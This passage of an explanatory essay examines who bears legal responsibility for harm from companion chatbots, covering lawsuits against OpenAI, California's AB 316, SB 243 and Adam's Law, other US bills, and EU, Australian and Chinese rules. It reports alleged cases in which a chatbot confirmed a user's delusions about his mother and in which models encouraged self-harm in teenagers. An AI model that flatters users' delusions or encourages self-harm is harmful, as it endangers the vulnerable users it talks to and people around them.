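Some plaintiffs are suing over what a ChatGPT user did to someone else. In these cases, the company can't point to a broken age rule or say that the victim misused the product. Everything in the right-hand column of the table is an allegation.

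| Case against OpenAI | Who was harmed | What the plaintiffs say OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | Suzanne Adams, 83, whose son killed her and himself in Connecticut in August 2025 | That GPT-4o tended to agree with users and that its safety tests had been cut short |
| Stalking case | A woman whose former partner stalked her | That its own system had flagged the man's account, and that she had reported him |
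| Tumbler Ridge | People killed or wounded in the February 2026 attack in Canada, and their families | That staff had reviewed the attacker's account eight months earlier and discussed telling the police |

Adams's estate alleged that ChatGPT had confirmed her son's delusions for months, including his belief that she was spying on him. The estate also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had approved the model's release. Adams had no account, no settings and no way to learn what the chatbot was telling her son. If the allegations are true, the case against OpenAI rests on its general knowledge that a model so ready to agree would eventually agree with someone dangerous. That knowledge is enough to create a duty to fix the model, but it would not have given anyone at OpenAI a reason to call the police in Connecticut.

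The woman in the stalking case alleges more specifically that she warned the company about the user. When a victim names the user and describes the danger, the company no longer has to find one conversation among hundreds of millions. Reading the complaint and checking the account takes little effort, so ignoring it would be hard to excuse. Some complaints are false, and an angry former partner might use one to get somebody's account closed, but that is a reason to investigate complaints rather than ignore them.

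The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs make the most serious allegation about what OpenAI knew, because they say people, not only software, had looked at the account. OpenAI has said it did not see a credible or imminent plan, which was its standard for contacting the police. The plaintiffs allege that some employees wanted to make a report and that their superiors decided against it. Records of that discussion would show what staff believed and who made the decision.

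Causation is uncertain in this case too. The attack came eight months after the suspension, and Canadian police had already visited the attacker over mental health concerns, so a report might only have led to another visit. After the attack, OpenAI disclosed that the attacker had opened a second account, which suggests that suspending the first had achieved little.

American law does not usually require people to protect strangers from someone else's violence, but there are exceptions. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens another person must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company receives similar disclosures, but it has no training in judging patients and has hundreds of millions of users. The comparison is most convincing when a human reviewer has read the conversation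 and someone can identify the likely victim. On the facts alleged, it fits the stalking case better than the Adams case.

### The Los Angeles social media verdict

The closest comparison from a jury trial is a social media case. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the case of a young woman who said that she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this had damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. Meta, which owns Instagram, argued that her difficulties came from other parts of her life, including her family. The jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $3 million in compensatory damages, with 70% of the responsibility on Meta ($2.1 million) and 30% on YouTube ($900,000). It also awarded punitive damages. Both companies rejected the verdict, and Google, which owns YouTube, said it would appeal.

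The 70 and 30 percent shares add up to 100, so the jury assigned no share to the young woman, her parents or the two companies that had settled. It would be a mistake to cite this split as a finding that the parents were blameless without knowing whether the verdict form listed them. If it did, the jurors considered the parents and gave them nothing, which would be evidence of how ordinary people judge parents after weeks of testimony. If the form listed only Meta and YouTube, the jurors could not have given the parents a share, and the split shows only how they compared the two companies.

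Companies sued in California have a reason to want parents listed on the verdict form, because each defendant there pays only its own percentage of damages for losses such as pain and distress. If jurors had assigned 20% of the blame to the parents and kept the ratio between the companies the same, Meta's share would have fallen from 70% to 56%. Chatbot companies will have the same reason, so the form's wording may determine how much blame a future jury can assign to parents.

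The split is also a poor model for dividing fault between a developer and a deployer. Instagram and YouTube are separate products that the same girl used, so the jury could ask which had hurt her more. But a companion app and the model inside it produce each reply together. A jury would have to decide how much of the reply came from the model's training and how much from the persona, which is closer to the problem of Cooper's stew.

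The verdict shows that jurors may hold companies responsible for design even when a young person had other troubles, and companies' main defence in the chatbot cases is that the young person had such troubles. But the verdict came from one jury in one county. Later cases have added little, because Meta has been settling. It settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, and Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that it settled again in October during jury selection for the second Los Angeles trial, which left Snap as the only defendant.

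### Which harms reach a court

Tech Justice Law had filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI before October 2026 and then filed four more. These sixteen cases are not a random sample of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users, so they can't show whether serious harm is rare or common.

To bring such a case, a family must first discover that a chatbot was involved. Sewell's therapist did not know, and Sophie Rottenberg's parents did not know while she was alive. Someone must then get into the account and find the transcripts. A lawyer who is paid only if the family wins will prefer a clear injury, a shocking conversation and a defendant with money. An adult who lived alone and was delusional for two years may have no relative to sue for him, and a teenager hurt by an app that two people run from home may find no lawyer willing to take the case. Harms like these could be common but rarely reach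 court.

The selection of cases can also make chatbots look more harmful than they are. The filed cases probably include some in which the person would have died anyway, since grieving families look for an explanation and can find one in a transcript. Court records also leave out people whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend or go to hospital.

Settlements also limit the evidence from verdicts. A company has most reason to settle when its own documents look damaging or the victim was very young, so the cases that reach a jury may be those the company thinks it can win. Even if companies won most trials, that would not show that most complaints were baseless.

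Internal files can show whether a company ignored a danger it knew about, which no survey can do. A single email may be enough, whereas measuring how often harm occurs requires evidence from thousands of conversations. If the San Francisco cases uncover a memo warning that GPT-4o encouraged despair, along with the reply of whoever decided to release it anyway, those documents would show that the company ignored the warning, however unusual the plaintiffs were.

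## Laws and company contracts that assign duties

Contracts and statutes can divide responsibility before an injury instead of leaving it to a lawsuit afterward. They can settle who must check a user's age, who must respond to a crisis and who pays if those duties aren't met. In the invented case, at least two contracts existed before the teenager started using the chatbot. The deployer had accepted the developer's terms to rent the model, and the teenager had presumably accepted the deployer's terms to use the app.

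### What developers' contracts require

OpenAI puts most duties on the businesses that build on its models. Under a 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement*, a business customer is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do in apps it has built. The customer also promises not to let minors use the service without a parent's consent. A customer that relies on users to state their own age will probably break that promise eventually. OpenAI could then sue the customer or cut off its access, but neither would cover the treatment of a teenager who had been harmed.

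Developers have disagreed about whether their models belong in children's apps. In 2025, Google's terms for its Gemini programming interface barred businesses from using it in apps aimed at people under 18 or likely to be used by them. Google offers Gemini to children under 13 through accounts that parents manage, so it evidently trusts its own safeguards more than its customers'. Anthropic limits its Claude app to adults, but its guidelines let other organisations build products for minors on Claude if they check ages, filter content and monitor for harm. Deployers can choose among these contracts, and the least careful may choose the developer with the fewest requirements.

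Anthropic also divides duties in what it calls Claude's constitution, a January 2026 document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the constitution, businesses that build on Claude, called "operators", take on responsibility for its appropriate use on their platforms when they accept Anthropic's usage policies. Claude should still direct users to emergency services when someone's life is at risk, whatever persona the operator has written. This division is sensible because the operator knows its own users and only the developer can train a model to resist a bad persona. But it depends on that training being effective, and the tests of long conversations suggest that training can't guarantee the model will resist.

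A deployer's customers usually have no contract with the developer. xAI, which makes the Grok models, tells business customers in its terms that their licence creates no "direct contractual relationship" between xAI and the people who use their apps. The family in the invented case would therefore have to sue the developer under tort law, which doesn't require a contract between them.

### What users agree to

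OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* set a minimum age of 13, or higher where a country requires it. Users under 18 must have a parent's permission and must ask the parent to read the terms with them. This leaves it to the child to tell the parent about the app. A teenager who wants help with homework may well do so, but one who wants to talk about something private has good reason not to. OpenAI can't tell from a click on "I agree" whether a teenager has told a parent.

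In the United States, the minimum age of 13 in a chatbot's terms comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a 1998 privacy law that requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data from children under 13. The age limit is therefore poor evidence that anyone has judged a 13-year-old ready for an artificial companion.

Companies also use their terms to limit what they might have to pay. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page on a website that tracks such documents, reports that OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 or the customer's fees for the past 12 months, and sends most disputes to individual arbitration. If a court applied that cap to someone who had paid $20 a month for the past year and suffered a $100,000 injury, OpenAI would owe $240. A court might well refuse to apply it, because in California, for example, minors can usually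 cancel contracts they have made, and no contract can excuse a company from responsibility for breaking the law.

Terms that make users responsible for checking a chatbot's answers make more sense when the users are professionals. In its *Service Terms*, OpenAI tells customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify what the chatbot writes and to use their own professional judgement about patients. Doctors have the training to do that, but a 15-year-old who asks a companion chatbot whether life is worth living can't check the answer in the same way. A similar warning would move the risk to someone who can't manage it.

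### Why a contract cannot settle moral responsibility

Businesses often sign indemnities, which are promises to pay somebody else's legal bill. OpenAI gives some business customers an indemnity against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. This wouldn't help a deployer whose user is injured, and many indemnities instead require the small customer to pay the large supplier's legal bill.

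Suppose a jury finds the deployer 60% at fault for the $100,000 injury, the developer 30% and the parent 10%, and the deployer has agreed to indemnify the developer. The developer pays the family $30,000 and collects the same amount from the deployer, so the deployer pays $90,000 in total. The family receives the same amount as it would without the indemnity. If the deployer is bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little and the developer bears the $30,000 itself.

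The deployer's indemnity doesn't make the developer less to blame, just as insurance doesn't make a driver less careless. If the developer's tests had shown that the model encouraged self-harm, the developer knew that before the deployer signed the contract.

The two companies also can't waive the rights of someone who never agreed to their terms. If a user with a delusion attacks his neighbour, the deployer can't enforce a liability cap or an arbitration clause against the neighbour. The terms may say that the user is responsible for how he uses the app, but that agreement binds only him and the company.

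Contracts can affect moral responsibility by creating duties. A deployer that promised to check ages has one more reason to do so, and a developer that relied on the promise has a partial excuse if the deployer breaks it. The excuse is weaker if the developer never looked at the app. A developer whose contract requires parental consent shows that it expects children to use the app, so it should find out whether the deployer is keeping them safe.

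### California's general rules

California, where many of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, already had a general rule on injuries that covers chatbots. According to a legislative analysis of the state's *AB 316*, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, except to the extent that the victim's own carelessness caused them. This fault-based rule applies to developers, deployers, parents and users.

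AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the statute's text on GovBuddy's *AB 316* page. Supporters said in a University of San Diego (2025) letter to the governor that companies could otherwise blame machines they had designed to act on their own, leaving injured people with no remedy. They added that even the bill's opponents agreed this should be the law. The American law firm Baker Botts rightly calls the prohibition narrow. AB 316 writes into statute roughly what the Canadian tribunal decided when Air Canada blamed its chatbot.

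California's AB 316 covers people who use AI, so it also applies to someone like Henry Brown, the fictional user who asked an AI to make money quickly, which led it to rob a bank by hacking. Brown could not defend himself by saying that the hacking was the AI's idea. But he could still argue that he had no way to foresee it, because the law still allows arguments about foreseeability and causation.

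AB 316 also lets a defendant present evidence of anyone else's comparative fault. A company that can no longer blame the chatbot may therefore try harder to blame the parents. The law removes one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability but does not address moral crumple zones.

### California's rules for companion chatbots

SB 243, also in force since January 2026, was California's first law written for companion chatbots. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires the deployer, which it calls the "operator", to tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might be fooled. An operator must also have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in crisis to a helpline. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against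 sexual material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

SB 243's protections for minors apply only when the deployer knows that the user is a minor. This is a weakness because it gives companies a reason to avoid finding out users' ages. In the invented case, the teenager gave a false age and the deployer accepted it, so the deployer could say it did not know the user was a minor.

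In September 2026 California passed a much stricter law, SB 1119, and named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed it with twelve other bills, he said of the technology companies' engineering that "parents can't compete". His argument gives the duty to companies because parents lack the capacity to do the job, regardless of who was to blame for earlier deaths.

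Eichen and Leong explain in *Adam's Law* (2026) that an operator must now either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Under another California law, a phone's operating system will soon collect the user's age at set-up and send apps a signal that puts the user in one of four age groups. For people who use a chatbot in a web browser, operators will need other methods, such as estimating age from a face or checking an identity document. Under the state's proposed regulations, operators could not rely on a birth date that the user simply types in.

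GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) page has the full statute, which would change the invented case at several points.

| In the invented case | Duty of the deployer from July 2027 | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The app accepted a false age | Use a better age check, or protect every user as a child | The phone passes on a wrong age that someone entered at set-up |
| The teenager talked to the companion every night for weeks | By default, turn off memory of past conversations and limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day | The teenager moves to another company's app when the time runs out |
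| The model encouraged self-harm | Take reasonable measures to prevent this | The measures fail, and the law gives the developer no duty to correct the model |
| Nobody received an alert | If it finds a credible and imminent threat, notify a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis helpline | The deployer chooses the helpline, or never decides that a threat is imminent |

The defaults are probably the most valuable part for families. Only a parent with a linked account can change them, so the protections stay on even if a child's parents have never heard of the app. ChatGPT's alerts, by contrast, work only after a family links its accounts. Adam's Law therefore requires something close to the cheaper design in the earlier cost example.

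The statute lets operators offer a helpline instead of alerting parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, although Lecher reported that they will have to alert parents. Either duty applies only once the operator itself "determines" that the threat is credible and imminent. A company with poor monitoring will determine this less often than a careful one, which raises Kolt's concern about rewarding firms for failing to control their AI. A court could respond by asking whether the company's crisis protocol was reasonable.

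If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. That would help families who may now have to sue to find out what happened.

A child who suffers actual harm from a violation of the main safety rules can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to hurt other people. An injured classmate could perhaps sue under it, since the statute lets "a child" sue, not only a child who used the chatbot. An injured adult neighbour would have to rely on the general rule about ordinary care instead.

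Adam's Law deletes SB 243's rules for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties don't start until 1 July. On a plain reading, California's companion-chatbot statutes won't require break reminders for children in those six months, although they will still require a suicide protocol for all users.

The second gap concerns independent audits, which large operators must have by 2029. Operators with yearly revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Character.AI earned far less than that and would have been exempt. The exemption spares small firms a large expense, but a small firm can run a dangerous app whose users need the protection of an audit.

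### The hundred state bills

Legislators in 34 American states introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature. Ten of the new laws have specific provisions for minors.

Most of the bills put nearly all the duties on the deployer. The deployer must typically remind users that they are talking to a machine, refer people in crisis to help, keep the chatbot from posing as a licensed professional, and report on safety each year. This division of duties fits the capacity principle reasonably well.

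Developers that only rent out a model have few duties. One Virginia bill, which the legislature sent for study instead of passing, would have covered any "developer, deployer, or agency" that made a companion chatbot available. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) recommends that a new bill clearly name both developers and deployers. Naming both would improve on California's approach, because a deployer can't retrain a model that encourages self-harm.

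A few laws burden users, mainly by requiring age checks. Colorado requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, so even an adult who wants help with a spreadsheet has to go through it. Legislators assign parents few duties and usually give them tools and rights instead, such as the right under the Virginia bill to decide whether a company may train its model on their child's messages.

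Other states place duties on attorneys general, who enforce most of these laws. JCOTS warns that their offices are often understaffed and handle every kind of consumer complaint. Where only the attorney general can sue, a family has no remedy under the chatbot law if the attorney general doesn't take its case, even if the violation is clear. California avoids this by letting injured people sue.

New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2026 that bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

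Whether a company has these duties depends on how the law defines a chatbot. California's laws exempt customer-service bots, some video-game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. JCOTS reports that several advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators added exemptions that the industry wanted. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes technology companies trying to write state rules that exclude some of their key products. Exemptions can be sensible, since people are unlikely to confide in a bot that tracks parcels. But a lonely child may confide in a talking game character, and the topics it can discuss matter to that child, not the kind of product it is part of. California at least limits its game exemption to characters that can't discuss mental health or self-harm.

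### Congress

JCOTS found in August 2026 that Congress had not yet passed a law on chatbots. The proposals differ greatly in who would have legal duties.

The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions and require everyone else to verify their age. It would also prohibit companies from offering any chatbot that encourages minors to commit suicide, harm themselves or be violent. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue the developer for a defective design or a failure to warn. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Of all the American proposals, this bill comes closest to guaranteeing that developers bear some responsibility, because it would also stop them from using contracts to escape liability.

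Other bills rely more on parents. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) describes one that would require parental safeguards and forbid romantic interactions with children. The SAFE KIDS Act aims at child safety, privacy and what its sponsors call parental empowerment, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). How much such bills would help depends on whether parents must find the controls and switch them on, which would leave most of the work to families.

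The House passed a package of child-safety measures on 29 June 2026 (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, give minors crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. Several senators called the House version "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). A Senate committee approved four bills of its own in August. One of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, still has to be reconciled with the House's version (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

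A federal law could also weaken protection by overriding stricter state laws, which lawyers call preemption. The SAFE BOTs Act would require a break reminder after three hours and block states from passing laws on the same matters. If courts read that restriction broadly, the three-hour reminder could replace Adam's Law's one-hour limit. An executive order of December 2025 discouraged states from regulating AI but made an exception for child safety, and JCOTS thinks this is one reason so many states concentrated on minors. As a result, adult users such as Sophie Rottenberg and third parties such as Suzanne Adams got less attention. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports on a September draft that would override state AI laws but also give AI companies a duty of care. Whether that is a good tradeoff depends on how much care the duty requires and whether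 injured people can sue companies that neglect it.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an older federal law that generally shields websites from liability for what their users post, might also protect chatbot companies. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) concludes that whether the law covers a model's output depends on technical details of how the system works, and argues against blanket immunity. That conclusion seems right for companion chatbots, because the company's model produces the replies rather than displaying what other people wrote, as a message board does.

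*AI Companies Should be Liable for the Illegal Conduct of AI Chatbots* (MacCarthy, 2025) proposes that a company should be liable for its chatbot's advice if a human who gave the same advice would be. This test works well for the encouraging reply in the invented case. It works less well for the missing alert, because an ordinary friend usually has no legal duty to call someone's parents. A company with software that reads a million conversations can do more than a friend can, so it should also have a duty that reflects this greater ability.

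### The European Union

The EU's AI Act mostly creates prospective duties. The provider, the firm that launches the chatbot, must design it so that people know they are dealing with an AI. A company that supplies a general-purpose model must give the provider documentation of the model's capabilities and limits. Cobbe and colleagues worried that firms in a supply chain can see only the firms they deal with directly, and this duty lets the provider see a little beyond them.

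The Act can also give duties to deployers, such as a school that gives pupils a tutoring bot. But the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal reasons, so a parent at home or an adult with a companion chatbot has no deployer duties.

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age or disability in a way that distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others. The ban could apply to a companion chatbot that exploits a teenager's loneliness to keep them talking, though a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm. The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, and ordinary companion apps don't normally fall into that category.

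The Act provides for fines but no compensation. Europeans seeking compensation will rely on the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and holds the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. The maker of a defective component can also be liable. In the invented case, the family could therefore sue the deployer over the app and the developer over the model, and recover the full amount from either if both were liable. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm and protects anyone a defective product injures, including a neighbour who never used it.

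Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by updates under their control or by their failure to supply a needed safety update. This suits chatbots, which companies change every few weeks. However, a companion chatbot launched in 2025 falls under the older rules, which were less clear about software, unless a later change is substantial enough for the law to treat the result as a new product. Courts will have to decide whether replacing the underlying model is such a change. It probably should be, because the model generates every reply.

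Two of the directive's rules directly affect parents. A company can't limit its liability to an injured person by contract, so a cap of a few hundred euros would have no effect. A court also can't reduce what the company owes because a third party contributed to the injury. If a defective app hurts a child, the company can't pay less because a parent left the alerts off, although national law may let it try to recover some of the money from the parent afterwards. The victim's own fault can still reduce the award. Lagodinsky's *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* also calls for a clear rule on the victim's share of responsibility that doesn't let developers neglect their own. The victim's share should be close to zero for a distressed 15-year-old.

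The directive also makes proof easier. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If a case is so technical that a defect or its effect would be excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume either one once the victim shows that it is likely. This may not be enough in suicide cases. In the earlier example of distressed teenagers, the chance that the chatbot caused any one injury was a third, which a court might not consider likely.

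European courts may also disagree about what counts as a defect. The directive's preamble distinguishes software, which is a product, from information, which is not. A company could argue that the reply the teenager read was information, like a sentence in an e-book. Judge Conway made a similar distinction in the Garcia case between a chatbot's design and the ideas in its replies.

The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims by presuming a causal link between a company's carelessness and what its AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so claims that allege carelessness rather than a defect depend on the ordinary law of each member state, and a family's chances may depend on where it lives.

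### Australia and China

Australia's online-safety regulator has been able to enforce industry codes on AI companion chatbots since March 2026. The codes require companies to check users' ages before a chatbot can provide sexual material or content that promotes self-harm, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. A 15-year-old can still use a companion chatbot under these rules. The codes mainly address harmful content, and a companion could deepen a teenager's dependence for months without sending any.

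Chinese regulators proposed a more demanding duty in draft rules for human-like AI, published in December 2025. If a user explicitly talked of suicide, the company would have to have a person take over the conversation, and it would have to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use AI for emotional companionship. Requiring a person to step in would address the complaint that companies detect distress and then do nothing, but it would be expensive. If a service the size of ChatGPT had 1.2 million such users a week and each needed half an hour, the company would need about 15,000 full-time staff, and they would read many private conversations.

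### Objections to these laws

Privacy groups object that companies can't check children's ages without checking everyone's. A face scan or a passport is a lot to ask of an adult who wants to talk anonymously about an illness. JCOTS reports concerns that age laws lead companies to collect more data about minors, and notes that teenagers can get around many of the checks.

Some age checks reveal much less than others. The signal from a phone identifies only which of four age groups the user belongs to, and cryptographic checks can confirm that someone is an adult without revealing a name. California also lets a company skip the check and protect everyone as a child. But adults on such a service would have a two-hour daily limit until the company knew that they were not children, so many would end up proving their age anyway. The privacy objection is a good reason to require the least intrusive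 method that works, but a weaker reason to keep relying on typed birth dates, since a deployer can't protect children if it has no idea which users are children.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from an American technology think tank, Ambrose (2026) calls age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans ineffective ideas copied from social-media policy. Ambrose prefers transparency, targeted safeguards and better parental controls, and warns that nearly 100 different state bills could produce a patchwork of rules that is costly to follow. That warning has some merit, though the rules may differ less than one would expect from so many bills. Eichen and Leong expect largely the same age-estimation methods to satisfy California and Colorado.

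JCOTS points out that relying on parental controls would require parents to manage different settings in many products. Common Sense Media's failed alerts are another reason for caution. Controls are useful when a company has already made the product fairly safe and the parent adjusts it, as Adam's Law intends, but they are a poor substitute for making the product safe.

Bans on companion chatbots can cut teenagers off from help. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* notes that Newsom vetoed a broader California bill in 2025 out of concern that it might in effect ban minors from using these chatbots altogether. The risk depends on how a law defines a companion. California's definition covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, and Eichen and Leong think it will probably include some general-purpose assistants.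 A ban with that definition could therefore also stop teenagers from using assistants for homework.

A narrow ban on apps built for emotional relationships would do less harm than a broad one. These apps did far worse than general assistants in Brewster and colleagues' tests, so a teenager who had to switch to an assistant would probably be safer. Some who were attached to a companion would still suffer when they lost it, so the law should give them notice and help finding other support.

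Parental consent protects most children but can endanger some. A gay teenager with hostile parents, for example, may need to ask a question without the parents seeing it. Adam's Law addresses part of this problem by letting an operator not notify a parent of a crisis if doing so would put the child at risk of serious harm. The operator must tell the child when it notifies a parent. The law also allows chatbots to give children information about abuse and neglect. A teenager with no safe parent to link to their account can still use the app with the default limits.

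The protection still has two gaps. The separate duty to notify a parent after a child has seriously self-harmed contains no exception for dangerous homes. A parent can also switch off access for a child under 16, and an abusive parent might do so to keep the child from telling anyone. Legislators could close the first gap by adding the same exception to that duty, and the second by letting a child who has lost access still reach a crisis line through the app.

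The last objection is that liability will make companies withdraw useful services. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the main dispute, which also concerns AI agents, as whether companies should pay for all the harm their systems cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. California's chatbot laws mostly take the second approach, since they hold companies liable only for breaking their rules. Even so, a deployer that negligently broke a rule affecting 10,000 children could face penalties of up to $50 million, which few small firms could pay.

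Adam's Law requires little of an operator that checks ages and keeps children off its service. Many deployers may do this out of caution. That is the right result for an app that can't be made safe, but it is a loss if children can't use a good tutoring chatbot. It would be worth counting, a year after the law starts, which kinds of service have shut children out.

Large companies may mind these laws less than the objection implies. In *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children's Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Hutchinson, 2026), the lawyer Kandi Parsons says businesses generally prefer their competitors to face the same requirements. Under a common rule, a company that checks ages carefully no longer loses users to rivals that don't. Parsons also expects free-speech challenges if states pass stricter laws.

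### Who bears the burden of each law

Many laws combine blame, prospective duty and capacity, so the last column of the table gives each law's main basis. Strict liability is listed under capacity because it falls on a party that can prevent or pay for harm, even if that party did nothing wrong.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who bears the burden | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
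| California's rule of ordinary care | In force | Anyone who is careless, including parents and users | Blame |
| AB 316 (California) | In force | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Blame, with one excuse removed |
| SB 243 (California) | In force, but its rules for known minors end in January 2027 | Deployer | Prospective duty |
| Adam's Law (California) | Signed, with most duties starting in July 2027 | Deployer, and users who must show their age | Prospective duty, assigned by capacity |
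| S 9051 (New York) | Passed by the legislature in June 2026 | Deployer, and teenagers who lose access | Prospective duty |
| GUARD Act (US) | Proposed | Deployer, and users who must verify their age | Prospective duty |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Proposed | Developer, and a deployer that modifies or misuses the system | Blame and capacity |
| AI Act (EU) | Partly in force | Developer and the firm that markets the chatbot | Prospective duty |
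| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Makers of the app and of its components | Capacity |
| Industry codes (Australia) | In force | Deployer, and users who must show their age | Prospective duty |
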